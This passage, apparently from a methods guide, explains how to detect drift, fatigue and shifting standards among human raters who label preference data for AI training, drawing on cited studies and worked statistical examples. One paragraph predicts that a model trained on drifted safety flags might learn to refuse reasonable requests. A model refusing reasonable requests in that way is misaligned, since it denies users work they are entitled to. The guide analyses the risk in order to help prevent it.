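Many preference pairs have no agreed answer, so they can't serve as anchors. They can still be used as hidden repeats, because a repeat is compared only with the same rater's earlier judgment. This works for pairs of poems as well as for pairs of answers about food safety. However, a repeat can show only that a judgment changed, and the change may be an improvement.

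In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as pressure or flattery, in invented dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, worked on about 175 others for two weeks, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. Self-agreement was 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, compared with 0.319 to 0.327 between different people. In the second round, the experts listed more consequences of giving in to the pressure (3.27 per text, up from 2.28), and the group as a whole worked faster on average. These changes look more like learning than carelessness, but the raters had also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice may not explain all of them.

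Self-agreement also falls short of 100% when the rater has not drifted. If a rater has an 80% chance of picking the same output each time, two separate judgments match 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Drift that cut the 80% to 70% would lower the match between early and late judgments only to 62%. A company would need about 1,000 repeats at each spacing to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A single rater would notice that many repeats, so self-agreement is better suited to monitoring a cohort than an individual.

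Repeats fail mainly because raters remember them. Memory raises self-agreement most at short gaps, so a decline in self-agreement as the gap grows may show only forgetting. A sensible plan is to begin with a gap of three or four weeks and compare the results with those at three and six months. The right minimum gap depends on the workload, since someone who judges 100 pairs a day will forget a pair sooner than someone who judges five. The company can test its choice by showing a few raters a mix of repeated and new pairs and asking which they recognise. It should also check the direction of the changes, because forgetting and carelessness change answers both ways, while a growing taste for long outputs makes most changes favour the longer one.

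Each repeat needs a new identifier and a reversed left-right order, and other pairs from the same prompt should not appear nearby. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly never gave a rater two pairs from the same question in a row, but still found qualified people highly inconsistent on complex answers. The paper estimates that running all its consistency checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days, so a company will have to check only a sample.

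A repeated pair has to be identical to the original, because similar prompts can deserve different scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compared the scores that raters gave to similar prompts. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, the median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these comparisons. Some of that difference may come from the prompts rather than the raters, so the figure can't serve as a baseline for drift.

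Very high self-agreement can also be a warning sign. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but changed many of the labels, while language models were more consistent in where each function began. Shvets proposes using such patterns to detect model-generated labels that are presented as human. A study of one expert is weak evidence for a general test, but a preference rater whose judgments on close comparisons never change over six months is worth checking.

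### What self-agreement to expect

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, still provides the closest baseline for preference labels. Across 75 comparisons repeated after three days, participants preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. A change from "slightly better" to "much better" counted as agreement, but a change to "about the same" did not, which makes the figure lower than it would be with a forced choice. The participants were judging answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and paid raters may be more or less consistent about strangers' questions.

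Repeat agreement was higher in a study of antithesis in research papers, also from October 2026, but its scale was easier to agree on. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers whether individual uses of "rather than" were annoying. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeats (76%) and the other to 67 of 80 (84%). Both found most items acceptable, which raises the percentage of matching labels, so these figures don't show that they were more consistent than the preference raters.

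The repeats showed no clear drift, but they were unlikely to detect any. One researcher changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Even if every change goes the same way, an exact test needs at least six changes to reach the usual 5% threshold. Items were also repeated only within a batch, so the repeats could not measure the largest shift, which came between batches. The second researcher found 5.6% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend inside either. The team had analysed the first batch before labelling the second, which may have influenced the later labels. A company that wants to measure drift over six months therefore needs some repeats six months apart.

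The first researcher felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on, but their overall rate of "annoying" labels showed no net rise. Asking raters whether their standards have changed can't replace repeated items.

### Giving old items to new raters

Suppose Marta judges 200 anchor pairs in January and gets 170 right. In July she judges them again and gets 154 right.

| | Right in July | Wrong in July |
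|---|---|---|
| Right in January | 144 | 26 |
| Wrong in January | 10 | 20 |

Her accuracy has fallen from 85% to 77%. McNemar's test asks whether that could be ordinary inconsistency, and it uses only the 36 pairs on which her result changed. If she were merely inconsistent, about 18 would have gone each way. The test statistic is

(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 7.1

and chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.8% of the time (p ≈ 0.008). The estimated fall is eight points, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 14.

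A company that runs this test on 100 raters should expect about one result as extreme as Marta's even if nobody has changed. If it tests only the raters who did best in January, it will find too many declines, because some of those high scores were luck.

The test also doesn't show why Marta's score fell. She may have picked up a shortcut, the reference judgments may be out of date, or the current instructions may contradict them. To help find out, the company gives the 200 pairs in the same weeks of July to ten new raters who have just finished training and have never seen them. If January's recruits averaged 85% on these pairs when they were equally new, and July's recruits also average about 85%, the anchors still work as they did and Marta has probably changed. If July's recruits average 77% and miss many of the same 26 pairs, the anchors or the instructions are the likelier cause. An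 average of 81% would suggest that about half of Marta's decline is her own. An average well above 85% would raise the suspicion of a leak.

One new rater would not be enough, as the newcomer in the stigma study shows. Ten are much better, but if the company now recruits different kinds of people, that could also explain a difference between new and experienced raters. Assigning start dates at random makes the two groups comparable.

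The same method works for ordinary pairs without reference judgments. The company draws a random sample of pairs that new recruits judged in January and gives them to July's recruits at the same stage, with the January instructions. Experienced raters who have not seen those pairs judge them too. Suppose both sets of recruits chose the longer output 52% of the time and the experienced raters now choose it 60% of the time. Neither the pairs nor a general change in recruits' tastes explains the difference, so the most likely cause is the experienced raters' time on the project.

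The sample has to be random. If the company picks pairs whose first labels looked surprising, many of those labels will change on a second reading simply because the first was a mistake. Old outputs can also make a general rise in expectations look like a difference between cohorts, because July's recruits may use newer chatbots at home and be stricter about January's outputs from their first day.

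## Judging whether accuracy falls with fatigue and long service

Two studies of long labelling projects found different results. In one, crowd workers labelled images for up to nine months and stayed about as accurate as at the start. This is good evidence that long service need not lower accuracy, at least on easy tasks and among people who choose to stay. In the other, three students labelled tweets, and their agreement fell steeply in about ten weeks, but the study can't establish the cause. Neither study involved preference labels, for which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that direct evidence remains limited. A company that wants to know whether its raters are tired or have drifted will have to test them, and the most informative test is to give them planned rest.

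### Crowd workers who stayed for months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) analysed three jobs on Mechanical Turk. Workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, wrote questions and answers about an image, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The description job ran for nine months and the other two for three. For workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, the study compared accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

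| Job | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Share of all workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 657 | 25% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 6% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 177 | 5% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A description or question counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, and a checker's vote counted as correct if it matched the majority. This measure could not have detected drift shared by all the checkers. But six months later, new workers voted on 15,000 of the same items and reached the same majority decision 99.3% of the time, so a shared change in standards is unlikely.

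The same people appear in both accuracy columns, so departures can't have raised the average between start and end. The final tasks also include the work people did just before they quit, when fatigue should be worst. But most workers never reached 100 tasks, and the table leaves out anyone who got worse and quit early. Even those who qualified had often done less work than "nine months" suggests. The median worker in the description group completed 349 tasks, or about 23 hours of work, which a full-time preference rater exceeds in the first week. The busiest 1% put in about 45 eight-hour days, but the averages don't show their accuracy separately.

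An average can also hide opposite changes in individual workers' accuracy. Accuracy on descriptions fell by 1.3 points overall, while individual workers' accuracy changed by an average of 3.3 points, up or down. Some of that individual change is sampling error, but probably not all. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, studied 63 crowd workers who judged whether web pages matched search queries. Of the two workers they plot as examples, one makes more and more mistakes while the other makes fewer.

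Accuracy was easy to achieve on the writing jobs, since someone who writes "the sky is blue" for every outdoor photograph will nearly always be right. To detect such repetition, Hata and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences that were distinct across consecutive tasks. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most workers lost only a little variety, but about 7% of those writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions had come to reuse stock phrases that fitted almost any image. A preference rater who relies on a shortcut could likewise pass easy accuracy checks for months.

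The researchers then tested whether workers were only as careful as they had to be. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a checking task that required a score of either 70% or 96% on hidden questions with known answers. Half the workers could see their score and the required score. Under the lower requirement, workers averaged 93.6% if they could see their score and 93.3% if they couldn't. Under the higher requirement, the averages were 95.2% and 94.2%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

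The requirement mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped after falling below it. A company that raises its pass mark may therefore see better average scores because weaker raters have left, even if nobody is working more carefully. The experiment is weaker evidence about long service, since workers completed only about ten four-minute tasks on average.

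If accuracy is stable, early work should predict later work. Among question writers with at least 200 tasks, accuracy on their first five tasks predicted accuracy on their last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every writer was assumed to be average. But five tasks contained about 70 questions and answers, so this result doesn't justify judging a preference rater on five labels. Even with 70 anchor items, the score of a rater who is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about four points.

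### Students whose agreement fell

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, sorted 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment between March and May. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with more than half of the drop between the fourth and fifth batches. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is hard to decide when political comment is indirect or ironic.

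The paper's main explanation is the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Kappa drops by 0.18 once the gap passes a minute and then stays level for up to a day, which doesn't look like a gradual change in standards. People's idea of a negative tweet is unlikely to change in a few minutes, so the tweets in the first row were probably unusual in some way.

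The students' pace adds to the suspicion that they were conferring. If two people start together at about 20 seconds a tweet and one is 10% faster, they are a minute apart after 30 tweets. It seems unlikely that three people working separately could have kept pace with one another on 901 tweets. The students had no access to one another's labels, but the paper doesn't test whether they discussed their labels. Without those 901 tweets, the overall kappa would be about 0.68 instead of 0.76.

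The low kappa for gaps of over a day could be a sign of drift, but the comparison pools all the batches, and long gaps were most common in the late ones, when the students also had university deadlines. Comparing short and long gaps within one batch would be fairer. Without reference answers, nobody can tell whether all three students got worse, one did, or one became better than the others at spotting irony.

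The students took more and longer breaks in the later batches, yet agreement kept falling. This counts against simple tiredness from labelling. If that were the cause, the extra rest should have improved agreement, unless the students spent the breaks studying for exams.

The paper recommends that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same items together in live sessions. Live sessions would probably raise kappa whether or not they improved the labels, because raters who work together can copy one another's mistakes.

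### Lapses within a single session

Image labelling also provides the clearest records of change within a session, because the correct labels are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) used CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 workers (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the second hundred images than on the first.

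If all the workers had average accuracy, chance would have produced only one or two falls that large. Chance produces more of them among less accurate workers, but most of the 18 cases are probably real. The images don't explain the falls, since other workers stayed accurate on them. Nine of the 18 workers had passed the dataset's attention checks, so passing such checks doesn't guarantee steady accuracy.

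Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 workers as models for simulated experts because their accuracy changed in distinct ways. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% correct around images 100 to 120 and then recovered later in the session. The third started well, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These workers show how sudden a lapse can be, but they are a poor guide to how an ordinary rater changes. The paper calls all such changes drift, though a lapse that ends within the session is not a lasting change in judgment. Judging 200 easy images is also much less tiring than reading long answers for a full shift.

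A company that tracks only each rater's cumulative accuracy will notice a lapse late. If a rater gets 900 of the first 1,000 anchor items right and only 70 of the next 100, cumulative accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. A separate score for the latest 100 items would show the drop to 70%.

### Run length, speed and position in the session

Long runs of the same label can mean that a rater has stopped thinking about each item. In the Setswana project, the average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the paper suggests an alert at 1.8. But run length also depends on how often a rater uses each label. If labels come in random order, the average run is about

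1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

In the final dataset, 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so chance would give an average run of 1.6 labels. A careful rater who found 60% of a batch neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.85 and trigger the alert. The training batch had only 65 tweets, so it is an unreliable baseline. A better test shuffles each rater's own labels many times and checks whether the real runs are longer.

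For preference labels, the useful check is how often a rater picks the same side. *SIPO* (2025), a project on image generators, placed the two images at random and discarded the work of raters who chose the same side almost every time. Short runs are normal, and a careful rater will produce about 16 runs of five or more same-side choices in 500 randomly placed comparisons. A run of 15 should occur in only one or two of every 100 such batches, so it is a more sensible trigger for an alert. This check catches people who click without looking, but it misses those who always choose the longer output, because random placement spreads their choices over both sides.

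Faster work is weak evidence of falling accuracy. Hata and colleagues' checkers went from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, and their accuracy rose slightly. The Setswana students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, while their agreement (kappa) held steady. The biggest change in speed came between the first two batches. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disputed.

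A rater's speed is informative when it leaves too little time to read the outputs. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word outputs take two and a half minutes to read. A rater who repeatedly judges pairs of that length in 15 seconds each is probably skimming, although a bad mistake in the first line can justify a quick decision.

A fall in accuracy over a session is the most direct sign of fatigue, provided the items come in random order. If the difficult prompts come in the afternoon, raters will look tired when they are only doing harder work. Earlier items can also influence later judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they scored the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that raters' judgments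 changed with the order of the items. Random order doesn't remove these effects, but it stops them from building up at one end of the day.

### Comparing shift lengths and breaks

The closest controlled evidence comes from language testing. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring speaking responses* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters who scored recorded answers from the TOEFL English test under four combinations of shift and session length. It measured accuracy on 5,446 answers with scores assigned in advance. Overall accuracy was high, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. Scoring speech is closer to preference labelling than sorting images is, because the rater has to follow the content and judge its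 quality.

In breast cancer screening, by contrast, specialists seem to become more accurate during a session. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read mammograms from over a million women. The specialists were no more likely to miss a cancer as a session went on, even after 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. The overall recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case from 74 seconds to 55.

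The team had good evidence against two other explanations. In part of the data, two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases was not responsible. The pattern also held across sessions of similar length, so it was not caused by fast readers working longer. But the specialists set their own pace and could stop when they felt tired. Raters with a quota have less freedom, and the paper cites a baggage-screening study in which performance declined over time only when the workload was high.

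The researchers think the specialists became less willing to call a case suspicious as a session went on. Rest partly reversed this decline. The recall rate started at about 5% after breaks of at least eight hours, and at about 4.7% when breaks as short as 20 minutes were also included. Recovery after rest therefore does not prove that a rater's attention had failed, because a rater's standards can also shift temporarily.

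Such a shift would not affect pairwise choices if it applied equally to both outputs. If raters flag harmful outputs one at a time, they would flag fewer late in the session. How many more harmful outputs they would miss depends on how cautious they were to begin with. The English specialists raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. In a Norwegian study that the paper describes, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%.

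The evidence for very short breaks is weaker. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, interrupted workers on Mechanical Turk with a comic or a small gambling game. Both kept people rating Wikipedia articles for longer, but the game led people to quit a quick image task. Accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. With 30 workers in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

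Two-hour sessions with proper breaks between them are a reasonable default for preference raters, who should probably be allowed to stop earlier if they feel tired. The right length depends on how long and difficult the outputs are, so the company should check its default against its own anchor scores.

### Telling fatigue from drift

Rest restores accuracy lost to fatigue but not accuracy lost to long service, so the most useful comparison is between rested raters now and rested raters earlier in the project. The company spreads anchor items at random through the working day and scores the first and last hours separately. These invented figures for one cohort show two ways accuracy might fall.

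| | January, first hour | January, last hour | July, first hour | July, last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fatigue | 85% | 82% | 85% | 75% |
| Drift | 85% | 82% | 78% | 75% |

A company that tested raters only at the end of the day would see the same seven-point fall in both cases. Adding the first-hour scores shows that raters in the first row still start the day as accurate as before but tire more quickly, while those in the second row are less accurate from the start.

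A night's sleep may not be enough to remove fatigue, though. Mou and colleagues describe a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which measured how closely each draft matched the version a senior colleague had reviewed. The match got worse during the day and partly recovered around midday, but the recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. A low first-hour score may therefore reflect weeks of overwork, which a longer break can test:

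1. Randomly choose half of the cohort for a paid week off, and keep the other half working as usual. Include everyone, not just the raters with the worst recent scores, which would tend to improve even without rest.
2. Give the resting raters no other labelling work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that strain from safety labelling could carry over into preference work for the same vendor.
3. Don't retrain anyone or change the instructions during the week. Otherwise, an improvement could come from the reminder instead of the rest.
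4. Test both groups in the first hour of the same day, before and after the week, using anchor items that they have not seen.

Suppose the cohort scored 85% in January, and both halves score 78% before one half takes a week off. Afterwards, the rested raters score 84% and the others 79%. Rest has added about five points, so fatigue caused most of the seven-point decline. If both groups instead score 79%, rest has made no visible difference, and either the raters have drifted or the anchors are out of date. Giving the same anchors to new raters helps show which. With 40 raters in each group and 50 anchors per rater before and after, the margin of error on the effect of rest is at least 3.5 points either way, so the test can't reliably detect small effects.

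The company should also check which kind of error the raters made. Inattention makes a rater both miss harmful outputs and flag harmless ones. If the tired raters' errors were mostly missed harmful outputs, and they flag more after their week off, their standards had probably shifted temporarily, as the mammogram readers' did.

Existing records can provide a cheaper first check. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) compared seven readers' first ten cases after a break of over an hour with their next ten, and found a higher recall rate in the first ten. Anyone with timestamps can make the same comparison for preference raters. But it covers only short-term effects, and raters who choose their own breaks may take them when the work is going badly.

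If rest restores accuracy, the company should test the same raters again after a month of normal work. If their scores have fallen again, the workload is the likely cause, and replacing the raters would only put new people on the same schedule.

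## Tracking and correcting a shift in standards

A rater can read every output carefully and still become harsher or more lenient over time. A general change in severity cancels out when a rater chooses between two outputs, so it matters most to companies that collect scores, pass/fail labels or safety flags. Examination researchers have a good statistical method for measuring these changes, and a large study found that they had almost no effect on final test scores. They are more likely to affect a single pass/fail label. A company can correct its pass rates if its raters judge enough anchor items, but there is little good evidence that feedback or retraining restores a rater's old standard.

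### Why standards move with the mix of items

People tend to judge an item partly against others they have seen recently, so their standards can move when the mix changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed for the last 650. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers did not change.

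In the follow-up experiments, answers changed mostly on the ambiguous dots in the middle of the range and hardly at all on the clear cases, a pattern that carelessness would not produce.

The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to keep their answers consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the shift but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

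The experiment closest to rating text had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews a leading explanation, range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge an item by where it falls between the best and worst they have seen lately, and by how it ranks among all the recent items. Suppose an answer leaves out how long frozen rice keeps. In March, it was better than 60 of the last 100 answers Marta had read. By August, it is better than only 10 of the last 100, so the same answer now looks poor to her. In a 2022 follow-up, Levari reduced or removed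 the effect by widening the range of the rare category to include more extreme examples.

Later experiments show that the direction of the shift depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with and without feedback after each dot on whether people were right. People widened the category as before when they got no feedback, but narrowed it when they did. The researchers suggest that people who get no feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate, while people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

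The widening effect also seems weaker on realistic material. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) asked 138 students whether statements about a person described mental illness. It found a small effect (p = 0.02), but the study had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on images of blood cells, some of them cancerous. Neither group's standard changed significantly without feedback.

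| Study | What people judged | Share of the rarer category | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levari and colleagues | Dots and faces | 50% to 6% | Wider | Not tested |
| Levari and colleagues | Research proposals | 33% to 4% | Wider | Not tested |
| Speerforck and colleagues | Statements about mental illness | 33% to 4% | Slightly wider | Not tested |
| Lyu, Levari and colleagues | Dots | 50% to 10% | Wider | Narrower |
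| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | Blood cells | 50% to 20% | No clear change | Narrower |

Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, and experts were less willing. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from their review that categories widen consistently when they have no clear definition, as with "blue", but inconsistently when they have one. Preference guidelines contain both kinds of category, such as "contains a factual error", which has a fairly clear definition, and "unhelpful", which does not.

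### What to expect when bad outputs become rare

None of these experiments used language model outputs, but we can infer from them that as a model improves and its harmful outputs become rare, raters who judge outputs one at a time, without feedback, would probably start to flag borderline outputs that they used to accept.

Suppose that in March, 30 of every 100 outputs are clearly harmful and 20 are borderline. Raters flag all the harmful ones and 30% of the borderline ones, for a total of 36. By August, 5 of every 100 are clearly harmful and 20 are still borderline. If the raters' standards hadn't changed, they would flag 11. If they now flag 55% of the borderline outputs, they flag 16, and the company underestimates how much the model has improved.

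The larger problem is that the flags have shifted toward borderline outputs, which received six of the 36 flags in March and 11 of the 16 in August. A model trained to avoid the outputs flagged in August would learn mainly to avoid borderline subjects, and might start refusing reasonable requests.

If reviewers tell raters after each item whether they were right, the prediction is the opposite, that raters will flag fewer borderline outputs and miss more of the harmful ones. A company can find out which is happening by tracking how often raters flag a fixed set of borderline anchor items. To test whether the falling share of bad outputs is the cause, it can randomly assign half the raters to a stream with enough old bad outputs mixed in to keep that share at the March level. Outputs that are merely wrong or badly written are better for this test than distressing ones.

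Each experiment lasted a single session, and Albrecht and Spektor point out that nobody knows whether the change is lasting or depends on what people have just seen. If it depends on what they have just seen, replacing raters would not help, because new raters would see the same mix of items and probably adopt the same strict standard.

### A severity term for each rater and period

Examination researchers use the many-facet Rasch model to separate harsh raters from weak essays. The version with drift, applied to outputs instead of essays, is

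log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(j) − β(i) − s(r, t) − d(k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(k) | Probability that the rater gives score k; P(k − 1) is the probability of the next score down |
| θ(j) | Quality of output j |
| β(i) | Difficulty of criterion i; accuracy may be harder to satisfy than politeness |
| s(r, t) | Severity of rater r in period t |
| d(k) | Extra difficulty of moving from score k − 1 up to score k |

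Each possible score has a total, which is the sum of the right-hand side over every step from the lowest score to that one. The lowest score's total is zero. The probability of a score is e raised to its total, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all possible scores. Only differences between the terms affect the scores, so analysts fix the average criterion difficulty and the average step at zero.

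With pass/fail labels there is only one step, and the probability of a pass is sigmoid(θ − β − s − d). Suppose that θ − β − d is 1.0 for some output and that Marta's severity was 0 in March. She passed outputs like it 73% of the time. By August her severity has risen to 0.4, and

sigmoid(1.0 − 0.4) = sigmoid(0.6) = 0.65

The rater's pass rate for the same output has fallen to 65%. The same increase in severity would cut a 50% pass rate to 40% but a 95% pass rate only to 93%, so a change in severity mostly affects borderline outputs.

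Readers need to check that figures from different studies use the same scale before comparing them. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* gives the standard formula with the right-hand side multiplied by 1.7 and one fixed severity for each rater. On that scale, a 0.4 rise in severity would cut the 73% pass rate to 58%.

The formula can't distinguish harsher raters from worse outputs if every output is new. Adding 0.4 to every rater's August severity gives the same predicted scores as subtracting 0.4 from the quality of every August output. Having several raters score the same outputs shows who is harsher than whom, but only anchors from March can show whether the whole team's standards have shifted.

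Even with anchors, estimates for one rater are imprecise. If Marta passes 73% of 200 equally difficult anchors in March and 65% in August, her estimated severity has risen by about 0.4 logits, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Including her ordinary ratings in the estimate can narrow the margin if other raters judge the same outputs.

### Linking each period to the last

The basic model treats Marta's severity in August as if it had nothing to do with her severity in July. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, adds the assumption that a rater usually starts each period close to where the last one ended:

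s(r, t) = s(r, t − 1) + a random change with standard deviation σ(r)

Each rater has a separate σ, and a larger σ means that the rater's severity changes more between periods. The model estimates σ from the ratings, starting from an assumption about how common strong drift is.

This needs less data because each period's estimate also draws on the neighbouring periods. Suppose that Marta's severity in July was 0 and typically changes by 0.15 a month. About 50 pass/fail labels from August, taken alone, suggest a severity of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. Weighting both pieces of information by their precision gives

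0.6 × (1 / 0.3²) / (1 / 0.3² + 1 / 0.15²) = 0.12

A fluctuation over 50 labels therefore doesn't lead the company to treat a steady rater as harsh. With nearly 500 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.1 and the combined estimate rises to 0.42, so the company can still detect a real change.

In Uto's simulations, the link reduced the typical error in the severity estimates by 0.079 when every rater scored every essay and by 0.124 when only two raters scored each one. A company that pays for one or two ratings per output is closer to the second case. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the simulated raters drifted exactly as the model assumes.

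Uto also tested the model on 134 real essays, which raters scored over four days. Three of the raters were told to grow harsher, grow more lenient or alternate, and the model's estimates matched those instructions. The linked model also fitted the scores better than the unlinked one. However, the test lasted only four days, and the method is meant to track raters for months.

The link between periods can hide a sudden change. If the company issues stricter instructions on 1 August, the model will at first treat part of the jump as noise and may spread the rest over several periods. The analyst should break the link at the date of any known change and start a new severity estimate there.

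A severity term also can't describe a rater who stops using the top and bottom of a scale, because that rater is harsher on good outputs and more lenient on bad ones. Uto therefore gives each rater separate step difficulties, d(r, k), and used them to correctly identify one rater told to use mainly the middle scores and another told to use mainly 1, 3 and 5. Marta's new dislike of answers that omit storage times needs a different extension, with a separate severity for each rater, criterion and period, which Uto credits to Hoskens and Wilson.

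### How much raters drift in practice

The most reassuring figures come from the testing company Measurement Incorporated, whose *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises its researchers' analysis of three rounds of school tests between 2016 and 2018. The researchers compared raters' scores with expert scores on benchmark answers. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, raters became slightly harsher on short English answers, and on essays they became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final result was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

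However, a student's result combines many answers, so one harsh judgment has little influence and opposite changes can cancel out. Errors in a safety flag on one output are not offset in this way. The researchers were also studying their own employer's programme, though the expert benchmarks make the result harder to dismiss.

Individual raters change more than these averages suggest. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) examined scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which American school students take for university credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, and others began to use the scale differently. Monitoring only severity would therefore miss some of the drift, but the study doesn't show how much harm the drift did, since a significant change can still be small. Uto cites studies, including Casabianca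 and Lockwood's work on classroom observation, in which some raters held steady and others changed gradually. Four of Uto's own ten ordinary raters changed noticeably within four days.

Experience may not prevent raters' standards from shifting. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes an earlier study of dramatic performances in which raters' severity changed significantly over a month, regardless of their expertise.

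One researcher in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study found "rather than" annoying more often in one batch than in another, a jump of 0.63 in log-odds. This is larger than Marta's 0.4, but it comes from one person and part of it may be chance.

In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on whether essays ended up in the right category, but a loss of discrimination (the ability to tell good essays from bad) had a larger effect. A company should therefore check that a harsher rater still ranks the anchors correctly. If so, a correction for severity may be enough, but otherwise no correction to the pass rate will fix the individual labels.

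### Feedback to raters

Telling raters that their standards have shifted is the cheapest remedy and the obvious one to try first. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried it while raters scored an essay from a Californian school examination. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave feedback to the team leaders, who interpreted it for their raters. Raters drifted towards the average severity, but the planned comparison with a control group failed. The researchers thought this was because team leaders may have shared what they learned with raters who were not supposed to receive feedback.

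The drift towards the average is therefore not evidence that feedback works, because raters may have influenced one another, and extreme early estimates tend to be followed by less extreme ones by chance alone. A company that wants a fair test should assign whole teams, including their leaders, to receive feedback or not, and make sure no leader supervises both kinds of team. It needs many teams, because 200 raters split between two teams provide only one comparison.

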